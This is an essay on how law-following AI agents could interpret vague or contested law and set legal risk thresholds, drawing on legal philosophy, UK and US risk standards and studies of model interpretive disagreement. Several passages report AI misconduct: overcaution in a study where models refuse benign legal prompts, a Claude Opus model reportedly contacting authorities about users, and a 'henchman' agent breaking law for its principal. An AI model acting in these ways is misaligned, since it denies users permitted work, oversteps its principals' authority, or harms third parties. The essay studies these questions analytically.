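# How law-following AI agents should handle vague and contested law

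## What the Law-Following AI paper asks of an agent when the law is unclear

A law-following AI agent does computer-based tasks for a person or organisation (its principal) and refuses to break the law while doing them, even when the principal tells it to. "Law-following AI", or LFAI, is also the name of a policy proposal to make this design compulsory for some agents. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also use the term for a research field that brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025. Refusal is easy enough to specify when the order is to commit murder or fraud. But much law is vague, and courts disagree about some of it and have never ruled on many questions. A law-following agent needs some way to work out what the law is in those cases.

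The stock example of unclear law is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic alone does not settle those cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. An agent instructed to obey the park rule takes on part of that responsibility.

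### Kinds of unclear law

A rule against vehicles in a park is vague about bicycles and roller skates. Its drafters can foresee these cases, just as anyone can foresee that a rule about headlights "after dark" will be uncertain at dusk. Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that some rules are vague throughout. Montana once required only that drivers keep to a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, and it is hard to identify a core of clear cases for that rule.

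Open texture is different from vagueness, though Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has used the two terms as synonyms, partly because of Hart's wording. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined the term for the fact that even a precise word can become vague when applied to a case nobody foresaw. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Better drafting can reduce vagueness but can't eliminate open texture, because no drafter can list the cases nobody has thought of.

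Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous 1958 exchange, raised a different difficulty. In his example, some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is almost indisputably a vehicle, so the words of the rule cover it, but banning the memorial looks silly. Fuller thought that law should always reach the reasonable result in such cases. Schauer disagrees, arguing that legal systems sometimes accept a silly result because the alternative is to let every judge, bureaucrat and police officer rewrite rules according to what they think best. Giving that freedom to an AI agent looks worse than giving it to a judge, because an agent that may set aside a rule's plain words to serve its purpose has an easy way around any rule its principal finds inconvenient.

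Courts can also disagree. For example, one appeals court might hold that an electric scooter is a vehicle, while another, reading an identical rule, holds that it isn't. Each ruling is authoritative in that court's territory until a higher court resolves the disagreement. The agent then has to find out which court's territory it is in, which is less obvious for software than for a person riding a scooter. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems, lists several locations that could determine this: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, and where the people it affects live.

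An unclear case may have a right answer that is hard to find, or it may have no right answer, in which case the law is indeterminate. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) defines the term by comparing the set of possible outcomes of a case with the set of legally acceptable ones. If the two sets are identical, the law is indeterminate for that case. If only some of the possible outcomes are acceptable, it is underdeterminate. An agent deciding whether to go ahead usually faces a question with only two possible answers, permitted or forbidden, so ruling out one settles the matter.

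Judges and scholars disagree about whether the law is ever indeterminate. Hart thought it sometimes is, and Showalter (2025) traces the theory that law sometimes "runs out" to him. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether courts should defer to government agencies on ambiguous statutes, the US Supreme Court majority said that every statute has a "single, best meaning", while the dissent said that Congress's instructions do sometimes run out. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively sides with the majority, against what he admits is a broad consensus of legal scholars. He is more confident that those scholars haven't done the philosophical work needed to justify their certainty.

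The philosophy of language does not settle the matter either. In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, Silk (2019) considers the view that every vague word has a precise boundary that nobody can know. He argues that even if "vehicle" had such a boundary, a legal system could still permit a judge to decide either way in cases near it.

When a legal question is hard but has a right answer, reading another fifty cases improves an agent's chances of finding it. If the law is indeterminate, there is nothing further to find, and more reading only postpones a choice that someone has to make. The agent often can't tell which situation it is in. Capps gives an example of a rule that falls in between: "guess which number from one to twenty a random-number generator selected." The rule has exactly one right answer, but nothing in it helps anyone reach that answer.

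### The proposal

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by four legal scholars, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the LFAI idea. It starts from the principal-agent relationship and assumes a loyal AI agent, one that acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. Loyalty alone doesn't settle what the agent does when breaking the law would serve the principal. An "AI henchman", as the article calls it, breaks the law in that case. It still obeys many laws, for the same reason that a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only when breaking them would do its principal more harm than good. A law-following agent refuses to break the law even when doing so would benefit its principal.

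"Law-Following AI" calls for agents designed to follow the law especially where they wield government power, because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from being sued or punished afterwards. It puts much more weight on core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law than on laws against jaywalking, and it is open to letting an agent take some legal risk.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines mostly involved hard-coding, in which programmers would translate a small, fixed set of legal rules into code before anyone switched the machine on. Legal scholars were understandably sceptical, given the open texture of legal language. A coded list of forbidden vehicles, for example, contains only the cases its author thought of, so it fails when an unforeseen case arises.

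O'Keefe and colleagues think that language models no longer need the law translated for them. A model can read a statute as the legislature wrote it, search for relevant cases, reason about how they apply and consult a lawyer when the question is hard enough. Consulting one every time would make the agent too slow to be useful. Their evidence includes LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, on which the 2023 model GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time. Language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time. Those scores are now very old, but the argument rests on the trend of improvement in models, which has continued.

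But an agent that reads law well may still not know what to do when the law is unclear. Even a perfect legal researcher would find it unclear whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park covers roller skates. Hard-coding the law at least forced someone to decide such cases in advance, if only by accident. An agent that works from the statute itself has to decide them as it goes, so its designers should give it a method for doing so.

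### Duties written for people

Unlike a human lawyer, an AI agent also has no legal duties of its own, strictly speaking, because current law puts duties on persons and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, admit that telling AIs to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows to follow it.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) sets out two ways to fix this. Under the Actual Approach, which O'Keefe prefers, legislatures would make AI agents "legal actors", with real legal duties but not necessarily any rights. Under the Fictive Approach, "the agent broke the law" is shorthand for "the agent did something that would have broken the law if a human had done it." The Fictive Approach has a large advantage because it needs no change in the law. Legislators have already used it. Kolt and colleagues note that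 recent AI statutes in California and New York refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime if "committed by a human".

So for now, an agent that wants to know its obligations has to ask what the law would require of a human in its place. Often that is easy, because whether a false statement to a customer is fraud doesn't depend on who types it. The comparison is harder when the agent does things that no human could do. O'Keefe lists many of these. For example, an agent might copy itself and delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, or erase its own memory. Many offences also depend on what the offender intended or knew, and people disagree about whether an AI system intends or knows anything. A new law written only for AI agents would have no human equivalent to consult. A rule that is clear for people can therefore fall in the penumbra when an AI agent applies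 it to itself.

### Own judgment or prediction

In Question 4 of the research agenda at the end of their article, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an LFAI should decide whether an action it is considering is likely to violate the law. They start from the premise that the agent refrains from whatever it believes would violate a law that binds it. Since the law is not always clear, they add a standard for that belief. The agent should be making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law, not merely producing a defence or a rationalization.

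A reasonable interpretation is most naturally understood as one that a competent lawyer could honestly hold, even if a court might reject it. This standard has to be forgiving because two competent lawyers can disagree in good faith about a real penumbral case, and a standard that demanded the correct answer would condemn one of them for bad luck. Because the standard is so loose, most of the constraint on an agent comes from the requirement that its interpretation also be in good faith. Competent lawyers often produce clever readings for clients, and such a reading can look the same on paper whether or not the lawyer believes it. *Law-Following AI* says that we need some way to tell the difference in an AI agent, and leaves finding a test to others.

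The agent could rely on its own considered judgment, looking at the statute, the precedents and anything else relevant to conclude what the law is. This approach is attractive because it works for any legal question, including ones that no court will ever hear, and because it is roughly what a conscientious official does.

*Law-Following AI* warns that an agent's own reading of the law might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that an agent ready to act on these could threaten the stability of the legal order. When a law professor publishes a wild theory of the Constitution, her colleagues argue with her, but an AI agent with the same theory acts on it, and if the agent is a popular model, a very large number of copies may do so in the same week. The agent may also study the question carefully and conclude that the law is indeterminate, in which case its judgment about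 what the law requires can't guide it.

O'Keefe and colleagues find the prediction approach more intuitively appealing. Under this approach, the agent treats as law what it expects the appropriate court to decide. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a legal duty as nothing more than a prediction of what courts will do to people who act in certain ways. It is appealing here because it ties the agent to an existing human authority. Courts settle disputes even where the law is controversial or indeterminate, so a prediction can still guide the agent when its own reading of the law does not. American lawyers also widely, though not universally, accept that it is the courts' job to say what the law is; the main dissent concerns the president's own power to interpret it.

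The approach has a gap in the executive branch, where the paper most strongly calls for LFAI. Many of the legal rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. One could tell the agent to imagine a court that did hear the question, but with no past decisions to extrapolate from, the agent would mostly be relying on its own judgment.

Tying agents to courts also gives judges a new kind of power. Elsewhere, the agenda considers a case in which a single district judge's ruling changes how every LFAI interprets a law at once, spreading that judge's idiosyncrasies or mistakes to all of them. It suggests sending disputes about the law governing LFAIs first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

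An agent predicting how a court would rule must also decide what to assume about its own influence on the outcome. Suppose it could bribe the judge, intimidate jurors, hide evidence, lie under oath or talk the president into a pardon. An accurate forecaster would count these possibilities because each would change the outcome, but none of them bears on whether the conduct was legal. An agent that counts them is estimating what its principal can get away with, as a henchman would, rather than predicting the law.

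*Law-Following AI* offers the "Erie guess" as a model for doing better. US federal courts often hear suits between citizens of different states, and in those suits they apply state law. When the state's own decisions don't settle a point, the federal court predicts how the state's highest court would rule. The practice takes its name from *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, a 1938 Supreme Court case. The federal court is predicting what actual judges would do, but it may not consider everything that could affect their ruling. For example, it would clearly be improper to predict a ruling for the defendant because the state court's swing justice is easy to bribe. The paper suggests that if LFAIs are to predict courts, similar limits should govern their predictions.

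For an agent, this would presumably mean predicting how an honest court would rule if it had all the relevant facts and decided on legal grounds. The agent would ignore the chance that anyone brings a case or finds the evidence, and bribes or shredded documents would not change its prediction. It is less clear how the agent should treat a judge's known leanings. A court's habit of reading statutes narrowly seems like fair evidence of how it would rule, and one judge's dislike of delivery companies seems like unfair evidence, but many cases fall between the two.

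Philosophers of law have long objected that the prediction theory is a poor account of what law is. A judge on the highest court who asks what the law requires can hardly be trying to predict her own vote. O'Keefe and colleagues grant in a footnote that the theory faces substantial criticism of this kind, but reply that someone who has to act under legal uncertainty may still be justified in using predictions. This limited reply seems right, because a person can use predictions to decide how to act without believing that the law consists of them.

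O'Keefe and colleagues adopt none of these options, but present the agent's own judgment, prediction and the Erie-style limits as research questions that would need answers before anyone could write a workable LFAI policy.

### Delivery carts in the park

In an imaginary city with Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, a grocery firm asks its agent to route electric delivery carts along the park's main path, at walking pace, to save eight minutes a trip. The agent considers what the rule would require of a human dispatcher. The comparison with humans works well here because people already do this job.

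The agent starts with its own reading of the rule. Kolt and colleagues say designers still have to choose an interpretive method, and the options include textualism (going by the words) and purposivism (going by the aim). Suppose this agent's developer chose textualism. The *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary*, which Schauer consults, defines a vehicle as a means of conveyance for transporting "people, goods, etc." A motorised cart full of groceries clearly fits that definition. The agent concludes that the rule forbids the carts, and on its own judgment it should refuse.

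Now it tries to predict how a court would rule. No court in the state has ruled on delivery carts. The council's minutes show that it passed the rule after complaints about exhaust fumes. The same words can support different rulings depending on the rule's purpose. Silk discusses a pair of cases, taken from the philosopher Scott Soames, in which a judge has to classify a skateboard. The judge can allow the skateboard if the rule is meant to cut pollution, and can keep it out if the rule is meant to relieve overcrowding. Electric carts produce no exhaust, but they take up room on the path.

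The agent looks at how the state's highest court has interpreted other ordinances. It estimates a 60% chance that the court would go by the rule's purpose and a 40% chance that it would go by the ordinary meaning of the words. If the court goes by purpose, the agent puts the chance of a violation at 10%. If the court goes by ordinary meaning, the agent puts it at only 60%, because a judge might think "vehicle" suggests something bigger and faster. The overall chance of a violation is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30.

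The agent could cheat by multiplying the 0.30 by the chance that anybody would ever take the firm to court. If that chance is only 2%, the chance of an actual ruling against the firm is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%. A henchman would use that lower figure. The Erie-style limits rule this out, because the odds of getting caught have no bearing on whether the carts are legal.

The agent should refuse the job if it follows its own reading of the law, but it predicts that the carts are probably lawful, with an estimated 30% chance that a court would find a violation.

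## How much legal risk an agent may run before it should refuse

An agent that sees a 30% chance of a violation still has to decide whether to send the delivery carts. If it refused whenever it had any doubt, it would refuse a lot of ordinary work, because an honest estimate of the chance of illegality is rarely zero. In Question 7 of their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an agent should be able to take actions that it predicts may be unlawful. They answer "probably not 'never,'" at least for some laws.

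They argue that it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts, and that nobody expects people to comply perfectly with every law anyway. A footnote quotes the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them in full. They add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Courts mostly rule on things people have already done, so if nobody did anything of doubtful legality, many doubtful questions would stay open. This last argument justifies little lawbreaking, though, because one electric cart driven openly along the park path is enough to bring the question before a court.

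O'Keefe and colleagues don't suggest a numerical limit on the legal risk an agent may run. Kolt and colleagues list the "assurance level" among the choices designers must make, and the options are probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees. A formal guarantee looks hopeless for a vague rule, since nobody can prove, for example, that a cart isn't a vehicle. That leaves some kind of legal risk threshold, a probability of illegality above which the agent declines to act.

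### A simple threshold

For illustration only, suppose that acting brings a gain of B if the act is lawful and a loss of L if it is unlawful, and that refusing brings zero. If p is the probability that the act is unlawful, the expected value of acting is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only when p is below B/(B + L).

If a violation by the carts would do as much harm (L) as a lawful trip does good (B), the threshold is 50%. The agent estimates a 30% chance of a violation, so it sends the carts. If a violation would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the agent refuses, even though its estimate is still 30%. For a crime like murder, L is so large that the threshold is close to zero.

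The formula's threshold rises towards 100% as B grows, so a principal could get its agent to accept a 95% chance of committing fraud if the gain was more than nineteen times the loss. A designer could prevent this by capping the threshold for each kind of law, regardless of the benefit.

L also has to stand for harm to whatever the law protects, which in the park might be clean air, safety or room to walk. Suppose L stood for the principal's expected penalty instead, and the fine is $100, the chance of paying it is 2%, and the shortcut saves the grocery firm $4 a trip whether or not it is legal. The expected penalty is $2, so breaking the rule leaves the firm $2 better off. By that measure the agent should send the carts however sure it is that they are illegal, which would make it an AI henchman. The problem is worse in government, because immunity often reduces the expected penalty to zero.

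Estimating the harm involves some of the same difficulty as reading the law. If the council cared only about exhaust fumes, an electric cart would do almost no harm, even if it counts as a "vehicle". An agent free to reason this way on every job could set L near zero for any rule it thought pointless. It seems safer for designers to set L in advance for broad classes of law and let the agent estimate only p.

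### Many copies with one reading

If 10,000 human dispatchers each had an independent 5% chance of misreading the park rule, about 500 would get it wrong, and the number would almost always fall between 430 and 570. Copies of one model might all share a single reading, and if that reading had a 5% chance of error, there would be a 5% chance that all 10,000 copies were wrong and a 95% chance that none were.

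The average number of mistakes is 500 either way, so the formula gives the same answer as long as the total harm is the sum of the harms each cart would do alone. Often it isn't. One cart on a path is a nuisance, but thousands would drive out the walkers. Suppose the harm per cart is B when one cart runs alone and nine times B when they all run. The right threshold for the fleet is then 10%, but a developer who considers each agent separately will set it at 50%.

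If every copy of an agent interprets a law the same way, one correction fixes them all. But this also removes the disagreement that helps people notice mistakes. For example, when half the dispatchers in a city avoid the park, somebody asks the other half why they don't.

### Legal risk in the British government

Human institutions already grade legal risk. According to Casey and Zhu's history of the practice in *From the Rule of Law to the Rule of Lawyers?* (2024), British government lawyers have had a public table of percentage bands since 2015. A plan is low risk if a legal challenge would have less than a 30% chance of succeeding, medium-low from 30% to 50%, medium-high from 50% to 70%, and high above that.

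The percentage doesn't settle whether a minister may go ahead. Under the *Attorney General's Guidance on Legal Risk* (Attorney General's Office, 2022), lawyers were to call a plan unlawful only if it had no "respectable legal argument" behind it, meaning one a government lawyer could properly put to a court. Richard Hermer, who became Attorney General after a change of government, told MPs that this risked diluting legal standards, as the Law Gazette reported. His replacement guidance, the *Attorney General's Legal Risk Guidance* (Attorney General's Office, 2024), changed "respectable" to "tenable" but defined it in much the same way. It also made relying on a merely tenable argument a last resort, and possibly inappropriate where a plan would significantly undermine fundamental rights.

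The current *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (Attorney General's Office, 2026), published on 8 September, drops the last-resort warning. Wherever a tenable argument exists, lawyers must now make clear that the minister can "properly and constitutionally" take the decision, even if the chance of losing in court is above 70%.

The versions also differ on how to treat plans that nobody is likely to challenge. In 2022 the chance of a challenge was one factor in assessing legal risk. Since 2024 lawyers have had to estimate what a court would decide if it heard the case, and to report the odds of a challenge separately. But under the 2026 guidance from the Attorney General's Office, low odds of a challenge are "an important factor in the Minister's decision".

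Jonathan Jones, who ran the Government Legal Department when it published the first table, points out in *New government, new legal risk guidance* that these changes together make it appear "constitutional and proper" to do something 90% likely to be unlawful when no court will ever consider it. He hopes ministers won't conclude that they can safely ignore the law. Under the formula, a 90% risk makes sense only if the benefit is more than nine times the harm. Jones doubts that the new text will change lawyers' daily work much, and thinks its main purpose is to make ministers bolder. In *Attorney General publishes new guidance to support lawyers across government*, the Attorney General's Office argues that the state needs to move quickly and that legal advice should help ministers find lawful ways to do things.

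Casey and Zhu had criticized the 2024 version for the opposite reason. They argued that lawyers only advise, that running a legal risk is a political decision for accountable ministers, and that the new wording could let legal advice block policy. Peretz (2024), in *The Policy Exchange Paper on the Attorney General's New Legal Risk Guidelines*, replied that lawyers would still only be advising, and that a likely defeat in court is usually a good reason not to proceed. Peretz seems right about lawyers, but the worry about blocking policy applies much better to AI agents, because a law-following agent that considers a plan too risky refuses to carry it out instead of just advising against it.

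### Legal risk in American tax law

US tax law offers a closer parallel because some of its rules bind the agent. An accountant who prepares a return with an unreasonable position can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is greater. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that what counts as reasonable varies. An ordinary position needs "substantial authority", meaning the legal sources supporting it are substantial relative to those against it. If the return discloses the position, a "reasonable basis" is enough. Tax shelters have to meet the highest standard, "more likely than not", which is a better than 50% chance of being right.

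Only the highest standard has an official percentage. As a rule of thumb, *How Tax Opinions Help*, by the law firm Wood LLP, puts substantial authority at about a 40% chance of winning and reasonable basis at about one in three. The table shows these as chances of illegality and adds the British test.

| Standard | Where it is enough | Highest chance of illegality |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (US tax) | Tax shelters | Just under 50% |
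| Substantial authority (US tax) | Ordinary positions | About 60%, unofficially |
| Reasonable basis (US tax) | Disclosed positions | About 67%, unofficially |
| Tenable argument (UK) | Ministers' decisions | No fixed limit |

At 30%, the delivery carts would pass every one of these tests, but that doesn't justify accepting the same odds elsewhere. When a taxpayer wrongly keeps a dollar, the Treasury loses a dollar, so L roughly equals B and the formula gives a threshold near 50%. Disclosure lowers the expected harm by showing the tax authority where to look, which makes a mistake easier to correct, so it makes sense that the law then tolerates more doubt. This reasoning doesn't apply to violent crimes, where nobody can undo the loss.

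Two features of the tax rules would suit an AI agent. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, the chance that nobody will audit a return is irrelevant to whether a position has substantial authority. The test is also objective, so the taxpayer's own belief makes no difference. Applying an objective test to an AI agent would avoid a dispute about what the system believes.

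The British test would suit an AI agent badly. It lets a minister rely on an argument that is very likely to lose, as long as a lawyer could properly make it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), by contrast, a "merely arguable" position fails even the reasonable-basis standard. Language models are good at producing arguments, so an agent that needed only a tenable one would seldom have to refuse.

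### Doubtful criminal statutes

American courts also follow the rule of lenity, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused when a criminal statute is still ambiguous after the usual methods of interpretation. Judges disagree about how much ambiguity the rule requires. An agent that predicts how courts will rule has to take lenity into account, because it lowers the chance of a conviction.

An agent that has already applied lenity in estimating whether an act is criminal shouldn't give itself the benefit of the doubt again when deciding how much risk to run. The usual reasons for lenity are that people deserve fair warning before the state punishes them, and that legislatures should define crimes. These are good reasons not to imprison someone for a past act, but poor reasons for an agent to go ahead with a future one, since nobody goes to prison if it declines. Lenity also doesn't protect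 the victim, whom a fraud can ruin even if it falls just outside the statute. An agent might therefore use lenity to lower its estimate of the chance that a scheme is criminal to 20%, and still refuse because its threshold for serious fraud is 1%.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing often does harm too, which the discussion so far has left out. The Lawfare proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that has to judge whether a target is lawful. It harms civilians if its standards are too permissive, but if they are too cautious, it may refuse to engage a lawful target and endanger allies who rely on the weapon.

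If refusing causes harm C, the threshold rises from B/(B + L) to (B + C)/(B + L). With L at nine times B and C at four times B, it rises from 10% to 50%. If C is larger than L, the agent should act under this formula even when it is certain that the act is illegal. The law excuses some violations of this kind, and Kolt and colleagues mention the defence of necessity. But an agent that breaks the law whenever it calculates that doing so is better is no longer law-following, which is another reason for a ceiling. The calculations would also be unreliable in war. The Lawfare proceedings quote a view that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.

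Over-refusal means refusing lawful and useful requests because they might be illegal. Language models already do something similar when they refuse harmless requests that look harmful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested this in criminal-law work with small models that an organisation can run on its own machines. It built on OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 benign prompts that seem toxic, and counted refusals in English, French and German. The models refused more when told they were working for a legal authority. The researchers cite a cybersecurity study from the same year in which explicit authorisation also increased refusals.

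These results come from small models, and larger ones may do better. The models more likely refused because words about crime and authority triggered habits from safety training than because they weighed the law and found the risk too high. A legal risk threshold can only help if the agent's refusals depend on its estimate of illegality.

Accurate estimates can also create legal problems. The Lawfare proceedings describe a hypothetical agent that has learned in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and so denies a man a request that it would grant a woman. Refusing him may break discrimination law. An agent's threshold for refusing therefore needs to come with limits on what evidence the agent may use.

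If most work passes through agents that never knowingly break a rule, their refusals together come close to perfect enforcement. People often resent this even for laws they support, as with speed cameras. Workshop participants also discussed European data protection law, where moving from selective enforcement to automated monitoring could cause rarely enforced rules to have effects that legislators never intended.

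An agent has to be careful about what it infers from lax enforcement. If the park's wardens have let ice-cream carts in for years because they see no harm in them, that is some evidence that the harm, L, is small. If the city has run out of money for wardens, the harm is unchanged and only the chance of a fine has fallen.

### Between acting and refusing

An agent in doubt can ask a lawyer. At a 30% chance of illegality, with L at nine times B, refusing has an expected value of zero and acting has a negative one. If a lawyer could settle the question, the agent would have a 70% chance of learning that the act is legal and gaining B, so the advice is worth up to 0.7B. Hiring a lawyer to save eight minutes on a single trip wouldn't be worthwhile, but the same answer would serve every copy of the agent on every trip, so the fee per trip could be tiny. The advice helps only if the lawyer knows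 something the agent doesn't, and when the law is unsettled, the lawyer may just offer another estimate.

Under the eCFR rules, a ruling that the tax office has issued to the taxpayer counts as authority, unless the taxpayer misstated or left out a material fact. A tax professional's opinion doesn't count. The grocery firm's agent could similarly describe the carts to the city and ask whether the ban covers them. It would have to include unfavorable facts, such as how wide the carts are. Asking would cause delay, and a court might still disagree with the city.

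Often the agent's best course is to do the same job in a clearly lawful way. Under the Attorney General's Office's 2026 guidance, a government lawyer's role includes suggesting changes to a plan that avoid or reduce legal risk. The delivery carts, for example, could take the road around the park and arrive eight minutes later.

Having that option also changes the threshold. Suppose a delivery is worth $20 to the firm and a violation would do $20 of harm. An agent that compares the park route with making no delivery sets B at $20, gets a threshold of 50% and drives through the park. But the agent can also deliver the groceries by road, so the park route adds only the $4 that the shortcut saves. With B at $4, the threshold is 4/24, or about 17%, and the agent should take the road.

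## How models read the same rule differently, and how a reading can be steered

The grocery firm's agent takes the road because it puts the chance of a violation at 30%, above its threshold of about 17%. If it had estimated 10%, it would have driven the carts through the park. The estimate depends on how the agent reads the word "vehicle". Another model might read it differently, and so might the same model after its principal rephrases the question.

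*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models disagree when they apply the same rules. The 56 rules came from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training its Claude models. The researchers reworded each one as a command, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." Most statutes are less vague than these rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would disagree over a tax code.

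### Five models and 56 rules

The test cases came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers randomly drew 5,000 English conversations of moderate length. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) represented a range of "reasonable interpreters". Each model was given a rule, a user's prompt and the chatbot's response, and judged, yes or no, whether the response complied.

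Entropy measures how much the panel disagrees. If a share p of the panel answers yes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. With five models, a 4–1 split gives −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72, and a 3–2 split gives about 0.97. Because a single dissenter raises entropy most of the way to its maximum, a high average may only mean that one model repeatedly answers differently from the other four.

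The panel first judged all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel split most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A soup recipe doesn't recognise any right, so it breaks the rule as written, but a reader who considers the rule's purpose would probably accept it.

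### Prescribing a method

One remedy is to tell every model how to interpret the rule. He and colleagues wrote twelve such instructions, based on a handbook by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The "Narrow" instruction corresponds to textualism and "Broad" to purposivism. The other ten are more specific maxims, such as treating an explicit list as complete. To save computation, they tested the instructions only on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using all 5,000 conversations. The table shows the panel's average entropy.

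| Rule, shortened | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The best method for each rule cut entropy by a quarter to a third, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. No method was best for all five rules, and a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results.

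Narrowing the set of permitted methods can increase entropy, although the paper argues that in principle it can't. If four readers agree and one dissents, removing three of the four leaves a 1–1 split, and entropy rises from 0.72 to 1. Prescribing a method can also disturb existing agreement. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all but one of the methods added more entropy per unanimous conversation than they removed per disputed one.

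### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule until different readers apply it the same way. The researchers tested this with a single Qwen model playing twelve readers, each using a different method, so the result doesn't show that five different models would agree. They picked the five rules the readers disagreed about most, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the smaller model worked from examples of difficult conversations, and the researchers kept the wording that caused the least disagreement. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for agreement among the readers and, with less weight, for staying close to the original text.

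For the best rewrites, average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. This effect is much larger than that of prescribing a method, but some of it probably comes from changing what the rule requires. For example, a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule not to "promote or condone" it. The soup recipe clearly satisfies the second rule but arguably violates the first. Most of the seven people who checked this rewrite saw no substantial change in meaning. They did object when the version without reinforcement learning turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

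An agent that has to obey a statute can't rewrite it the way a developer can rewrite its own principles. If the agent changed "vehicle" to "petrol vehicle", it would be making law. The city council could use the method before passing the park rule, by showing a draft to a panel of models and checking where they disagree.

### Textualism and purposivism

Textualists read a law according to what a reasonable reader would take its words to mean, while purposivists read it according to the problem it was meant to solve. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, apply both approaches to a boy called Tom, who wants to ride his small bicycle in Hart's park, where vehicles are banned. The park guardian argues that in ordinary language a vehicle is anything that carries people. Tom's side replies that keeping out children's bicycles does nothing for the peace and safety of the park.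 Tom wins in their formal model, but only because they assume that the argument from purpose is stronger, and the guardian would win if the ranking were reversed.

Whoever chooses an agent's method of interpretation makes the same kind of ranking, usually without knowing whom it will affect. With the delivery carts, textualism favours the walkers, while purposivism favours the firm if the rule is meant to limit exhaust fumes. Purposivism can also forbid more than the text does. If the rule was meant to relieve crowding, a purposivist might keep out a horse, which few people would call a vehicle.

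Both methods can go badly wrong. The classic problem with following only a rule's words appears in the story that opens Licato (2021), *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, in which a robot guard enforcing the park rule blocks an ambulance on its way to an injured person. Purposivism gives an agent more room to act on its own idea of what is good. Anthropic has reported that its Claude Opus model might contact the authorities about conduct it found "egregiously immoral". Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that a principle favouring responses "less risky for humanity in the long run" may explain this behaviour. A broad enough reading of that principle could justify reporting a user.

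A developer can't stay neutral by leaving the method open. Given no instruction, all five models on the panel leaned towards the broad reading on average, though for a few rules most of them leaned the other way. A developer who says nothing therefore mostly gets purposivism by default. When a judge chooses between these methods, she gives reasons in public and a higher court can overrule her. A developer's choice has no such check unless someone adds one, and it applies to every customer at once.

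### When models agree

Even if a prescribed method made every model agree, the shared reading could still be wrong. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models to decide 500 questions taken from US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. The models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, but with the court only 46% to 54% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The court's decision isn't a perfect standard because the judges themselves disagreed, but the models' agreement with each other clearly wasn't evidence that they had reached the court's answer.

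Agreement among models can also hide a real ambiguity. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking regulation gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's reading. A panel of those models would show low entropy on a question that experts dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related objection that when judges ask a chatbot for a term's ordinary meaning, they assume there is one correct answer.

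### Asking again, and asking differently

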